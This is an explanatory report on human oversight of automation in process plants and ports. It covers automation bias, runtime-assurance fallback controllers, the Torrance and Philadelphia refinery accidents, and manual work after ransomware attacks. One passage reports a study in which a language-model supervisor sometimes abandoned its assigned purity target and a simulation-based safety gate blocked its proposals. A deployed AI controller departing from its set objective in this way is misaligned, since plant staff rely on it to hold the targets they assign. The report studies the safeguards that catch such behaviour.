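Abbas and colleagues tried to get closer to a live warning with a hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden condition from a sequence of readings. They report that it was 95.8% accurate in the alarm flood and predicted some failures well in advance. They suggest that when the model predicts an operator will fail, the system could offer to take over if the operator approves. But an operator who is close to failing in an alarm flood is in a poor position to judge that offer. They also propose sending the warning to a supervisor, which might be better, though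 they point out that this would disclose information about the operator's state.

### Less work instead of more advice

Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes an experiment on a different kind of help, in which 11 experienced operators working at a Canadian ethylene plant each handled the loss of a refrigeration compressor on a realistic simulator. While they were isolating the plant, a valve stuck open although the screen showed it as closed, and they had to find it.

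In some runs, automation the plant had introduced about 20 years earlier did most of the isolation, so operators made about eight moves instead of 120. In some runs, the alarms adapted to the state of the plant, which cut their number from about 250 to five. Both changes made the work feel substantially easier. With the automation, the plant also sent less material to the flare, which burns off excess gas.

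The researchers held the feed rate steady and measured the total flaring until the operator identified the faulty valve. The total therefore depends heavily on how long the search took, and the lower figure suggests that operators with fewer routine moves to make found the valve sooner. Knowing in advance that a valve would fail helped them.

The evidence that better alarms reduced flaring is less clear. The operators' trainer and his fellow researchers write in *Chemical Processing* that flaring was about the same with and without the adaptive alarms. The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), reports that alarm management significantly affected both workload and performance. The magazine article covers four scenarios, and the journal paper covers six, including an intermediate alarm design.

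This is a small study of one plant, but it tested trained operators in a demanding upset and found a benefit, whereas the formaldehyde adviser had shown none. The ethylene plant's automation made more than 100 of the moves itself instead of telling a busy operator what to do next, as an adviser does. A refinery might therefore gain more from automating a well-understood shutdown and removing useless alarms than from giving an overloaded operator an AI adviser.

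### When the automation fails

Neither experiment tested what happens when the help goes wrong. The ethylene automation worked throughout, and Abbas and colleagues treated the adviser's settings as the best possible.

Psychologists have studied such failures by comparing degrees of automation. The degree rises as a machine moves from collecting information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and as it does more of the work at any stage. According to the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, a higher degree of automation gives better results while the automation works but worse results when it fails.

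Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They cite a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them co-wrote. It found that a higher degree of automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse manual performance after it failed (−0.34). Higher automation was also associated with lower situation awareness (−0.29) and somewhat less workload (−0.24). These correlations measure how consistently each outcome rose or fell with the degree of automation, not how many more mistakes people made.

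The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation that also chose an action. In these experiments, the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This could matter a great deal for AI advisers, because a program that recommends a valve setting also chooses an action. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same group in Berlin.

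The Berlin group worked with AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system that resembles a small process plant. People keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits while an aid helps them diagnose faults. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that did different shares of the work. In the meta-analysis, its results have a correlation of 0.91 with the degree of automation while the aid worked, and −0.82 after the aid failed. Two earlier AutoCAMS experiments gave opposite results for manual performance after a failure, so more automation does not always make it worse.

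A much larger experiment in air traffic control supports part of the effect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 102 students a program that highlighted aircraft on converging paths and another 102 a program that moved the aircraft apart by itself. Each program missed six of 30 conflicts. Students whose program only highlighted aircraft resolved the missed conflicts faster, perhaps because they were still judging every pair of aircraft themselves.

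Griffiths and colleagues also asked students about their fatigue, workload and trust every three minutes. Students caught fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed when they reported more fatigue or a heavier workload than usual, and caught more when they reported more trust in the automation than usual. In the team's previous study, however, higher trust was associated with slower responses. Operators' reported trust would therefore give a control room little basis for adjusting its automation.

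Trained crews may behave differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected drop in performance after an automation failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. To measure awareness, operators were asked which readings were important, not what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators did rate themselves as feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

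The first of these objections is the strongest. An aid that still works should help with a broken valve, as the automation did at the ethylene plant, but that is little evidence about an aid that gives wrong instructions. The evidence for the lumberjack effect has a similar gap, since most of the 18 experiments used students. Its defenders accept that whether it applies to complex workplaces is still an open question.

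### Automation bias

A complete breakdown of an AI adviser is easy to notice. An adviser that keeps running but gives wrong advice may be more dangerous because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. This bias leads to two kinds of error: missing a problem that the aid did not point out (an omission error) and following wrong advice (a commission error). At Toledo, ignoring the filling tower because an adviser had not mentioned it would have been an omission error. Sending naphtha into the idle gas plant because an adviser recommended it would have been a commission error.

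*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias. Complacency, a related problem, appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for board operators in any serious upset.

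Some training helps with omission errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a process-control simulation with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced the aid missing a fault during training, while the rest only heard that it might. Those who had experienced a miss later made fewer omission errors, but were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. They had apparently learned to doubt the aid when it raised no alarm, but not when it gave a diagnosis. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that an aid's failure made a strong impression on the people using it. A plant that wants its operators to question diagnoses should therefore let them experience wrong diagnoses as well as missed alarms in training, and test whether this works.

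Explanations are another possible remedy. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who found the advice easier to understand also reported better situation awareness. This is a correlation, and people who already understood the plant may have found the explanations easier to follow. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested the idea more directly by making automation show what it was doing. This helped when the automation controlled individual components, but they could not reproduce the benefit when it carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent would do.

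An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. An adviser built on a language model could explain a wrong diagnosis fluently, and an operator with little time might accept the diagnosis because the explanation sounds right. A useful explanation has to point to something the operator can check, such as a flow reading from a separate instrument.

A plant can also force the operator to check the AI's advice. It could hide the recommendation until the operator has entered a diagnosis, or require them to open the display with the relevant readings first. The button in the formaldehyde experiment did neither, and a click showed only that someone had acknowledged the advice. But real checks take time, and at Toledo's average rate, about five new alarms would arrive during a one-minute check. Forced checks therefore make most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending flammable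 liquid into an idle unit.

### What a short session can show

Simulators let researchers test many people on the same fault, which no real plant could do safely. They are useful for comparing two screens or finding out whether people can follow an AI adviser's instructions. If an adviser does not help in a simulated upset, its supplier needs a good reason to think it will help in a real one.

Results from beginners are harder to apply to a working control room. Beginners may gain more from advice than experienced operators would, because they know less to start with, but they may also be worse at spotting bad advice. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments partly to work out how to use novices in a field that depends on experts.

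Rare failures are a bigger difficulty for these experiments. If an adviser is wrong in one upset out of 200, and 47 people each handle three upsets, researchers can expect less than one wrong recommendation in the whole experiment. They therefore make failures common, as Griffiths and colleagues did by having the automation miss one conflict in five. People who have just seen an aid fail tend to watch it more closely, so these experiments may underestimate how much an operator would rely on an adviser that had been right for a year. A session of an hour or two also cannot show how much skill operators lose over months of following advice.

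A plant with its own training simulator could run a more realistic test. Operators would use the AI adviser in their normal refresher sessions. Its diagnoses would all be correct until, without warning, it gave one that was wrong and that a separate instrument contradicted. The plant could then count how many operators noticed the error before acting on the diagnosis.

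## Can a plant be brought to a safe state in time?

A plant can often reach a safe state in time, but only if engineers have worked out beforehand what that state is and the equipment that state depends on still works. In 2015, a refinery unit in Torrance, California, sat in standby for almost two days and then exploded. In Philadelphia in 2019, a refinery operator began draining a highly toxic acid two minutes and 21 seconds after a pipe burst, but could not start the water spray meant to contain the leak.

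### Why a plant is harder to stop than a crane

When a crane loses power, its brakes close and hold the container in place. That is awkward if the container is hanging over a truck, but standing still does not usually make the crane more dangerous.

A plant is still full of hot, pressurised material after its feed stops. In a distillation column, the hot metal keeps boiling the liquid for a while, and liquid from higher up drains down and raises the level at the bottom. If the cooling water keeps running after the steam stops, the vapour condenses and the pressure can fall so low that the column sucks in air. In a reactor that produces its own heat, stopping the cooling pump along with everything else could cause a runaway reaction. Operators therefore have to shut a plant down in the right order and keep some equipment running.

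Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a ground vehicle can stop somewhere safe, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep circling. A crane is like the ground vehicle, but many process units are more like the aircraft.

A shutdown also means a start-up later. The accidents at Texas City and Monaca both happened while staff were bringing equipment back into service. Managers may therefore hesitate to shut down for a good safety reason, as well as because of the cost of lost production. But they need to compare the danger of stopping with the danger of carrying on, which the managers at Toledo underestimated.

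### Forms of fallback

The mildest fallback is to switch off the learned controller and return to PID control or manual operation. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes PID as still the main form of basic control in chemical plants, so many units have a PID loop to return to, though the column at Yokkaichi does not.

Switching from a learned controller to a PID loop or a human operator should not make the valves jump. Suppose the learned controller has a valve 62% open, the error is 4 points and the PID loop's proportional constant is 2. The proportional term contributes 8 points, so the integral term, which stores past error, has to start at 54 to keep the signal at 62. If it still holds an old value of 40, the signal drops to 48 and the valve suddenly closes by 14 points. Control systems avoid this by continually resetting the idle loop to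 match the valve's actual position, which engineers call bumpless transfer. For manual operation, the system holds the last position until the operator changes it.

A plant can still be in a bad state after a smooth transfer. If the learned controller has opened the valve much too far, bumpless transfer keeps it there, and the PID loop or the operator then has to correct it.

Standby goes further, in that operators stop the feed but keep the unit warm and some of its material circulating, as Toledo's managers considered doing. The unit is then quicker to restart, but during standby it still contains flammable material and depends on steam, power, cooling and working valves.

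An automatic trip, such as a shutdown by the safety instrumented system, can act within seconds, even if no one knows the cause. But it cannot remove the heat or material already in the equipment, and a faulty sensor can trip a plant that is running normally.

In the most serious cases, operators may have to remove the material by draining it to an empty vessel or sending gas to a flare. This moves the hazard away from the damaged equipment, as long as the receiving vessel has room and the valves still respond.

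### A time budget for the operator

Suppose a drum is 60% full, its level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, and liquid will spill into a gas line at 90%. The time available is:

(90 − 60) / 2 = 15 minutes

Suppose a drum is 60% full and rising 2 points a minute, so it reaches 90% in 15 minutes. The operator needs four minutes to notice the rise, seven to work out the cause and three to act. That makes 14 minutes, which leaves one to spare. At 4 points a minute, the drum reaches 90% in seven and a half minutes, while the operator is still working out the cause. The fastest rise this operator can handle is 30 points in 14 minutes, or about 2.1 points a minute.

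These times are invented, and a plant would need to measure its own on a simulator. It should also consider how much the times vary, not just the average. If the response takes 14 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes and a normal distribution, the operator will be late about 37% of the time. To be late only one time in ten, the operator would have to average about 11 minutes. At Toledo, two operators had 16 minutes between the high-level alarms and the overflow, and they were dealing with much more than one drum.

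A learned controller could shorten this time without anyone noticing. If it learns to keep the drum at 75% because the unit runs more efficiently there, a rise of 2 points a minute leaves only seven and a half minutes. Engineers can prevent this by limiting the normal level as well as the emergency one. They can also restrict how far the inlet valve opens, which slows the fastest possible rise.

### Switching before it is too late

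If a person would be too slow to bring the plant to a safe state, the plant needs an automatic switch. Runtime assurance checks a controller while it runs and overrides it before it causes harm. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in an F-16 and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

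Simplex is a form of runtime assurance that was intended for process control from the start. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a software architecture for process-control systems and dates it to about 20 years earlier. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has been able to verify, a simple backup controller that has been verified, and a decision module that switches between them.

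The module has to switch to the backup controller while the plant is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which that controller can keep the plant within its safety limits indefinitely. Waiting until the plant crosses a limit would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

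For the drum, suppose the backup controller can slow the rise steadily to zero over four minutes. The level rises at half its original rate on average during that time, so it goes up by another 2r points, where r is the rate at the moment of switching. If L is the level in per cent, the margin left is:

h = 90 − L − 2r

The drum is recoverable if h is zero or more. To allow for delay, the module switches to the backup when h falls below a small positive number, ε:

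switch to the backup if h < ε

Suppose ε is 3. If a drum's level is at 80% and rising by 2 points a minute, h is 6, so the learned controller keeps running the plant. If the level is at 80% but rising by 4 points a minute, h is 2 and the backup takes over. An ordinary high-level trip would respond the same way in both cases.

The margin has to cover how far the plant's state can move between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set it from the fastest rate at which the state can change and the time between checks. A drum rising by 4 points a minute gains 2 points in 30 seconds, so an ε of 3 is enough for checks every 30 seconds if the rise is not speeding up much.

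### When the plant model is wrong

The calculation relies on a correct model of the plant. If the inlet valve has become sticky and the backup needs eight minutes instead of four to stop the rise, a drum at 80% and rising by 4 points a minute will peak at 96%. The drum would overflow even though the module switched to the backup at exactly the time its formula gave.

A bad sensor could stop the module from switching at all. At Toledo, where one instrument read 67% on a full drum, the module would have calculated an h of 23 and left the learned controller in control.

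Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safety guarantees no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst plausible behaviour, such as an eight-minute response. With a rise of 4 points a minute, the module would then switch at 71% instead of 79%. Switching earlier is safer but gives the learned controller a smaller operating range.

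Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to recover some of that room by using several backup controllers and working out the safe region for the current conditions as the system runs. In their tests, this kept mobile robots safe when the researchers introduced faults. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can remove the need to verify the backup controller in advance, which is useful when that controller is complicated. Both approaches still need a good model of how the machine moves or how the plant responds.

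According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A stuck valve or the failure of a computer that both controllers share could still make it fail, so a plant with runtime assurance also needs its separate safety instrumented system.

Operators also need to know which controller is in charge. Some designs return to the main controller as soon as the danger has passed, while others stay with the backup until a set condition is met. For a plant, it would often make sense to require an operator's approval before the learned controller takes over again. Otherwise the two controllers could keep swapping control while the operator is trying to find out what went wrong.

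### A safety check on an AI supervisor

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a related idea on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, a language model proposed new targets for the purity of the column's two products. Before the ordinary controls could act on them, a program copied the column's state and simulated the next 30 minutes. If the forecast broke any of nine limits, the program blocked the proposal and kept the last targets it had accepted.

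The check prevented the worst results. In one set of conditions, the language model sometimes abandoned the purity target, and the accumulated error in the worst run was 11.46 without the check and 0.77 with it. The error with the check was about twice that of a conventional model-based controller. In a small follow-up test, a one-line change to the language model's instructions stopped it from abandoning the target at all.

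But in a larger test, 534 of the program's 590 interventions occurred because the required purity was the same as the safety limit. This left no room for normal variation, so the program could block reasonable proposals as well as bad ones. Operators at a real plant with limits set this way would probably learn to ignore the check or switch it off.

The program also had an unusually good model for its forecasts, an exact copy of the simulated column, although it assumed that the feed would not change further. The experiment therefore didn't test how well the check would work on a real column with fouled equipment and faulty sensors. The last accepted targets are a weaker fallback than a verified backup controller, because they might no longer suit the column's condition.

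The language model also handled feed disturbances poorly, producing about ten times the error of the conventional controller. It did better at moving the column to new targets away from its normal conditions, and Rosenthal recommends using it only for that.

Few plants use learned controllers so far, and *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a way to certify them. It proposes deciding after training whether a controller is fit to use, with PID or model-based control as a fallback. A controller that passed would still need checks during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that neither testing nor verification can guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

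### Counting layers of protection

Plants usually rely on several safeguards, and engineers can use layers-of-protection analysis to estimate how well they work together. The analysis multiplies how often a dangerous event starts by the chance that each safeguard fails.

Suppose the drum's level control fails once in ten years. The operator fails to respond in time one time in ten, the planning figure that HSE uses, and an automatic trip fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an overflow is:

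0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. If the level rises too fast for the operator to respond, the operator's layer gives no protection and the chance becomes 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 a year.

This is a useful way to judge a learned controller that makes upsets rarer but harder for people to handle. If the controller halves the number of upsets but leaves the operator unable to respond, the risk of an overflow is five times what it was before. It would have to make upsets ten times rarer to keep the risk from rising.

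The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose half of the trip's failures come from a level sensor that the operator also relies on, so that the operator fails whenever the sensor does. The chance of an overflow then rises from 1 in 10,000 a year to about 1 in 1,800, even though neither safeguard looks less reliable on its own. The accidents at Torrance and Philadelphia both involved safeguards that were not independent.

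### Torrance: an unsafe standby

The unit that exploded at ExxonMobil's Torrance refinery was a catalytic cracker, which mixes heavy oil with hot powdered catalyst to break it into lighter products such as gasoline. The powder circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbon vapour and a regenerator, where air burns deposits off the powder. Gas from the regenerator then passes through a turbine, called an expander, and through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates that give off sparks.

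CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how the unit entered a standby mode called Safe Park. At 12:50 p.m. on 16 February 2015, the expander was vibrating so badly that the control system stopped the oil feed, shut down the expander and air blower, closed the valves between the reactor and regenerator, and injected steam. Nobody had to react quickly because the control system did this automatically.

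During Safe Park, hydrocarbons remained in the unit's main distillation column and the precipitator stayed on. Two barriers were supposed to keep the hydrocarbons away from the precipitator. Catalyst would pile up on the closed valves and form a plug, and steam would keep the pressure in the reactor higher than in the column so that hydrocarbons could not flow back into the reactor.

The plug never formed because six years of abrasive powder had worn a gap of about 100 square centimetres in one of the valves. The catalyst fell below the lowest level sensor within nine minutes. The refinery had regularly tested whether this valve could move, but not whether it could seal.

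Managers wanted to repair the expander without shutting down the whole unit. They reused a special permission from a similar job in 2012. It required at least 2,000 pounds (about 0.9 tonnes) of steam an hour, but nobody had calculated whether that was enough. On the morning of 18 February, steam was escaping from a pipe joint workers had opened near the expander, a sign that the valve was leaking. One manager asked in meeting notes whether the leak invalidated the permission, but the work went on.

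The supervisor told the board operator to reduce the steam so that workers could approach the joint safely. By 7:16 a.m., the main steam flow had fallen from about 9 tonnes an hour to 3.4. Hydrocarbons then flowed from the column through the reactor and the worn valve towards the precipitator. A maintenance supervisor's gas monitor sounded at 8:07, and several more did at about 8:40. Operators evacuated the area and raised the steam flow to about 16 tonnes an hour, but at 8:48 the precipitator exploded. Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries suffered while running away, and a large piece of debris landed close to tanks containing hydrofluoric acid.

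The operators had 41 minutes after the first gas alarm, far longer than in the drum example. But turning off the precipitator at that point may not have prevented the explosion. CSB cites industry sources suggesting that such equipment can still contain ignition sources hours after it is switched off. Managers had a better opportunity to prevent the explosion in the two days before, when they could have shut the unit down.

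The CSB identified several reasons why the refinery did not fully shut down the unit. The unit would restart faster from Safe Park, and the company believed that a full shutdown could expose workers to greater hazards. Nobody had analysed the danger of relying on steam alone. The refinery had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for operating in it, so no rule required a shutdown when a barrier failed.

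The staff also did not monitor the barriers directly. They took the valve's closed position as evidence of the plug and the steam flow as evidence of the pressure. An existing instrument could have shown that the plug was missing, but managers did not check it. It had indicated about 5 psi of pressure from the catalyst in 2012 and indicated almost none in 2015. The pressure sensors for the steam barrier could not reliably show whether the pressure was higher in the reactor or in the column.

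In 2012, the same repair had been done safely with slightly less steam, but that time the catalyst plug had formed and the column's pressure was about half as high. By 2015, a leaking heat exchanger was adding light hydrocarbons to the column and raising its pressure, so the permission was in effect based on plant conditions that no longer held.

The barriers were not independent either. The worn valve destroyed the catalyst plug and also let steam through to the open joint, so managers reduced the steam. Multiplying the two barriers' chances of failure would have missed this connection.

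One operator asked whether the minimum steam flow should be much higher. The supervisor replied, "No, the engineers have looked at it." The operator was skilled enough to spot the problem but had no authority to stop the job.

According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery's new owner has since written a Safe Park procedure, checked both barriers, and changed the controls so that the precipitator switches off when the main air blower stops.

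### Philadelphia: acid drained, water delayed

At the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, operators had minutes to act. One unit used hydrofluoric acid (HF) to make an ingredient of gasoline. HF can form a toxic cloud, so the unit had two emergency systems that an operator could start from the control room. One drained the acid into a separate drum, and the other sprayed water to absorb any acid in the air.

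Shortly after 4 a.m. on 21 June 2019, a corroded pipe elbow burst and released a cloud of about 95% propane and 2.5% HF. The timings below come from the CSB's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022).

| Time since the rupture | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | First HF detector alarm |
| 1 minute 50 seconds | The cloud ignites, and the control room loses its link to the water pumps |
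| 1 minute 59 seconds | The unit's backup power supply fails |
| 2 minutes 21 seconds | The control-room operator starts draining the acid |
| 12 minutes | The operator tries to start the water pumps, without success |
| 22 minutes | A vessel of liquefied gas explodes |
| 39 minutes | A supervisor in firefighting gear starts a water pump by hand |

The refinery's target for starting the drain was two minutes and 30 seconds, and the operator met it with nine seconds to spare. That was a good response, given that the first alarms were for vibration and low flow, a field operator's explanation was garbled over the radio, and the cameras went black when the cloud ignited. Another field operator, who had just escaped from the unit, then radioed the control room to drain the acid and shut everything down.

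The system drained about 154 tonnes of HF. It was designed to do this in seven to eight minutes, and at that speed it would have finished more than ten minutes before the largest explosion. That explosion threw a 17-tonne piece of steel across the Schuylkill River. The vessel that had held most of the acid was about 43 metres from the one that exploded. CSB concludes that draining it helped prevent a catastrophic release, although the drum that then held the acid was only about 61 metres from the explosion.

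An automatic system could have started the drain about two minutes sooner, because three HF alarms sounded within ten seconds of the rupture. An earlier drain would not have stopped the fire, since most of the fuel was propane from other equipment. An automatic system could also shut down the unit on a false alarm, which is a reason to require several detectors to agree.

The case for starting the water automatically is stronger. Operators could control the pumps remotely for only one minute and 50 seconds after the rupture. The refinery's target for the drain was two and a half minutes, and an operator who took that long to start the pumps would have been too late. A field operator later tried to reach the pumps on foot but had to turn back because of the heat.

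The refinery estimated that about 2.4 tonnes of HF escaped and that the water captured 0.9 tonnes of it. CSB knew of no effects outside the refinery. Five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries. Five days later, the company announced that it would close the refinery.

Draining and spraying were meant to be separate safeguards, but the fire disabled the water system's controls and could have disabled the drain as well. In an earlier accident of this kind, in 1987, a crane at Marathon's refinery in Texas City dropped a load that broke an HF pipe. The crane also damaged a sprinkler meant to control such a leak.

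Draining the acid also left the unit's other hazard, hydrocarbons, in place. The unit had no remotely operated valves to cut off the large hydrocarbon supplies beyond the broken elbow. Flames from the leak heated the bottom of the liquefied-gas vessel until it burst. CSB concludes that such valves could have shortened the release and prevented the explosions. Operators eventually closed valves at the edge of the unit by hand, and the fire burned until about 8:30 the next morning.

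CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute, which publishes the industry's guide to HF units, to require remotely operated isolation valves and fire protection for critical controls and power supplies. The 2021 edition of the guide only advised refineries to consider fireproofing the cables.

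## Can work go on by hand when the automation fails?

In June 2017, a cyberattack disabled the computers at two Rotterdam container terminals owned by the same company. The older terminal had resumed some work within three days. The automated one, Maasvlakte II, handled no ships for at least a week.

Few companies would switch off a busy terminal or factory to test whether people could run it by hand, so much of the evidence comes from cyberattacks. These attacks are imperfect tests because they mainly destroyed planning and office computers and often left the machines' own controls intact.

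### Two terminals in Rotterdam

The malware, NotPetya, displayed a ransom demand but encrypted computers beyond recovery. It reached Maersk, the Danish shipping group that owns APM Terminals, through an infected update to Ukrainian tax software. On 27 June it spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) counts 17 terminals that had trouble with their cranes and gates. Maersk shut down its entire network. A manager explained in Fox Business' *Blinded by Cyberattack, Shipping Giant Maersk Slowly Restarts Operations* that the company also left its backup system off for fear of infecting it.

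Reports from that week disagree about whether the older terminal kept working. According to Daily Maverick's *Rotterdam container terminal goes manual amid cyberattack*, company spokesman Tom Boyd said on Wednesday 28 June that staff were using manual processes and handling 4,500 containers that day. But DutchNews.nl's *Smart port in Rotterdam confounded by cyber attack* (2017) cites a Dutch newspaper's report on Thursday night that APM was idle, with all cranes out of action, and dates the older terminal's partial reopening to Friday afternoon. On reopening, it accepted only export containers arriving by truck, according to NL Times' *Ransomware-hit Rotterdam port terminal reopens; Few Dutch businesses claim damages*. APM Terminals' *Cyber-attack update* (2017), issued that Friday, described the older terminal as having "limited productivity".

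Boyd's figure is hard to believe, because 4,500 containers a day would be about 1.6 million a year, far more than Auckland handles with its computers working. He may have quoted the number due that day, or the manual work may have broken down by Thursday. Still, the older terminal did handle ships during the disruption. According to SeaIntel analysts cited by Seatrade Maritime News, ships stayed at that terminal for three days on average, twice as long as usual, apparently because it was also taking ships diverted from elsewhere.

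The accounts of Maasvlakte II are more consistent. SeaIntel found that ship handling there stopped for a full week. Smith (2017), in *World’s Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*, reported APM Terminals' announcement on Sunday 2 July that all its terminals had resumed operations. At Maasvlakte II, this meant only that trucks could start collecting imports on Monday. On 5 July, Port Strategy's *APMT terminals re-open after cyber crash* (2017) reported that ship and train handling was still expected to restart the next day. If it restarted then, the terminal had handled no ships for nine days.

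The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reports that Maersk's Los Angeles terminal closed from 27 June to 1 July. It also quotes Maersk's chief executive, Soren Skou, who told investors that affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days, but that cannot be right for Los Angeles or Maasvlakte II.

DutchNews.nl attributes the older terminal's earlier reopening to its cranes, which could work independently of the computer system. The quay cranes at Maasvlakte II have no cabins, so an operator needs a working link from the desk to move anything. The cranes probably explain part of the difference in reopening times, but two terminals are too few to prove it. NotPetya may also have damaged Maasvlakte II more. The Maritime Executive's *APM-Run Terminal May Have Had Cyber Loopholes* (2017) cites a Dutch newspaper's claim that the terminal operating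 system there had no antivirus protection or firewall separation as late as 2015. The company would not confirm this. It could also send ships to the older terminal, which gave it less reason to improvise at the new one.

### Why a terminal can stop when its cranes still work

The Maritime Executive gives another reason for the stoppage. It reports that both Rotterdam terminals closed for a week because staff could not access the records of who owned the cargo and where it was going. Judging by the company's own notices, the older terminal was closed for less than a week, but missing records could have held up both.

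A crane driver sees a steel box with a number on it. To load the box onto a ship, the crew also has to know its weight, its destination, and whether it holds anything dangerous. Heavy containers go low down, and a container shouldn't end up beneath others bound for later ports. Before a truck collects an import, somebody must check that customs has cleared it and that the driver is allowed to take it.

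Staff can rebuild part of the container record by walking through the yard. If the yard holds 20,000 containers and one person can write down four numbers and positions a minute, the job would take one person about 83 hours, or 20 people a little over four. But staff can't read every number in a tightly packed stack, and their list won't include weights, owners or customs papers. Those have to come from shipping lines and authorities, if they have copies and the terminal can still reach them.

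The list also goes out of date as soon as work resumes. The 25 cranes in the earlier example, each making 15 moves an hour, would make 375 changes an hour. If the terminal restarts its computers from a backup made eight hours before, up to 3,000 containers will not be where the software expects them. An automated crane could then try to collect a container from an empty space, so staff have to enter the moves they recorded by hand before they switch the automation back on.

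Rotterdam reopened for exports before imports, which fits this explanation. An export container arrives by truck with its paperwork, and staff can write down where they put it, but an import depends on records the terminal already held. Maasvlakte II planned to start releasing imports on the same Monday that Maersk reopened its key applications.

### Nagoya kept its ships moving

The port of Nagoya in Japan had a similar problem in 2023, but kept more of its work going. At about 6:30 a.m. on 4 July, the shared system that ran its five container terminals and central truck gate stopped. An hour later, the system's printer produced a ransom note. The attackers had encrypted all eight physical servers and every virtual server running on them. This account comes from *名古屋港のコンテナターミナルにおけるシステム障害を踏まえ緊急に実施すべき対応策について*, a review by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT).

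Trucks could not deliver or collect containers until the terminals reopened on the afternoon and evening of 6 July, about two and a half days after the failure. But crews kept loading and unloading ships, using printed work instructions. The attack disrupted the schedules of 37 ships, with delays of up to about 24 hours, but reportedly none skipped the port. Ship work may have been easier to continue because a ship arrives with a long list of containers to move, while each truck driver wants one particular container from somewhere in the yard.

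MLIT praises this manual work but warns against relying on it. The port managed to work by hand because some of its staff had worked there before the computer system existed. The review reports the view that preparing to do everything by hand would be unrealistic. Nagoya had a continuity plan for natural disasters but not for a system failure, and the ministry found that hardly any terminal operating systems in Japan had a plan for one.

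Restarting was slow because the backup contained malware too. Engineers restored the servers by noon on the second day, then spent until the following morning finding and removing the malware. They then repaired a broken link between two parts of the system, and staff checked its data against the containers in the yard. About 60 people worked on rewriting lost data, according to MSSP Alert, citing the Japan Times.

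### Norsk Hydro's missing orders

The aluminium maker Norsk Hydro had to work without its normal systems for much longer. Ransomware hit the company, which had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, on 19 March 2019. Hydro disconnected its whole network and refused to pay. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Hydro's communications chief, Halvor Molland, compares the next six to eight weeks to throwing every computer and mobile phone out of the window.

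Most of Hydro's factories could continue after the 2019 cyber attack because their production equipment was not directly connected to the office network. The smelters ran partly by hand to avoid infection, according to Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019). The attack disrupted the extrusion business most. That business, which makes parts by pushing hot aluminium through shaped dies, was running at half capacity two days later.

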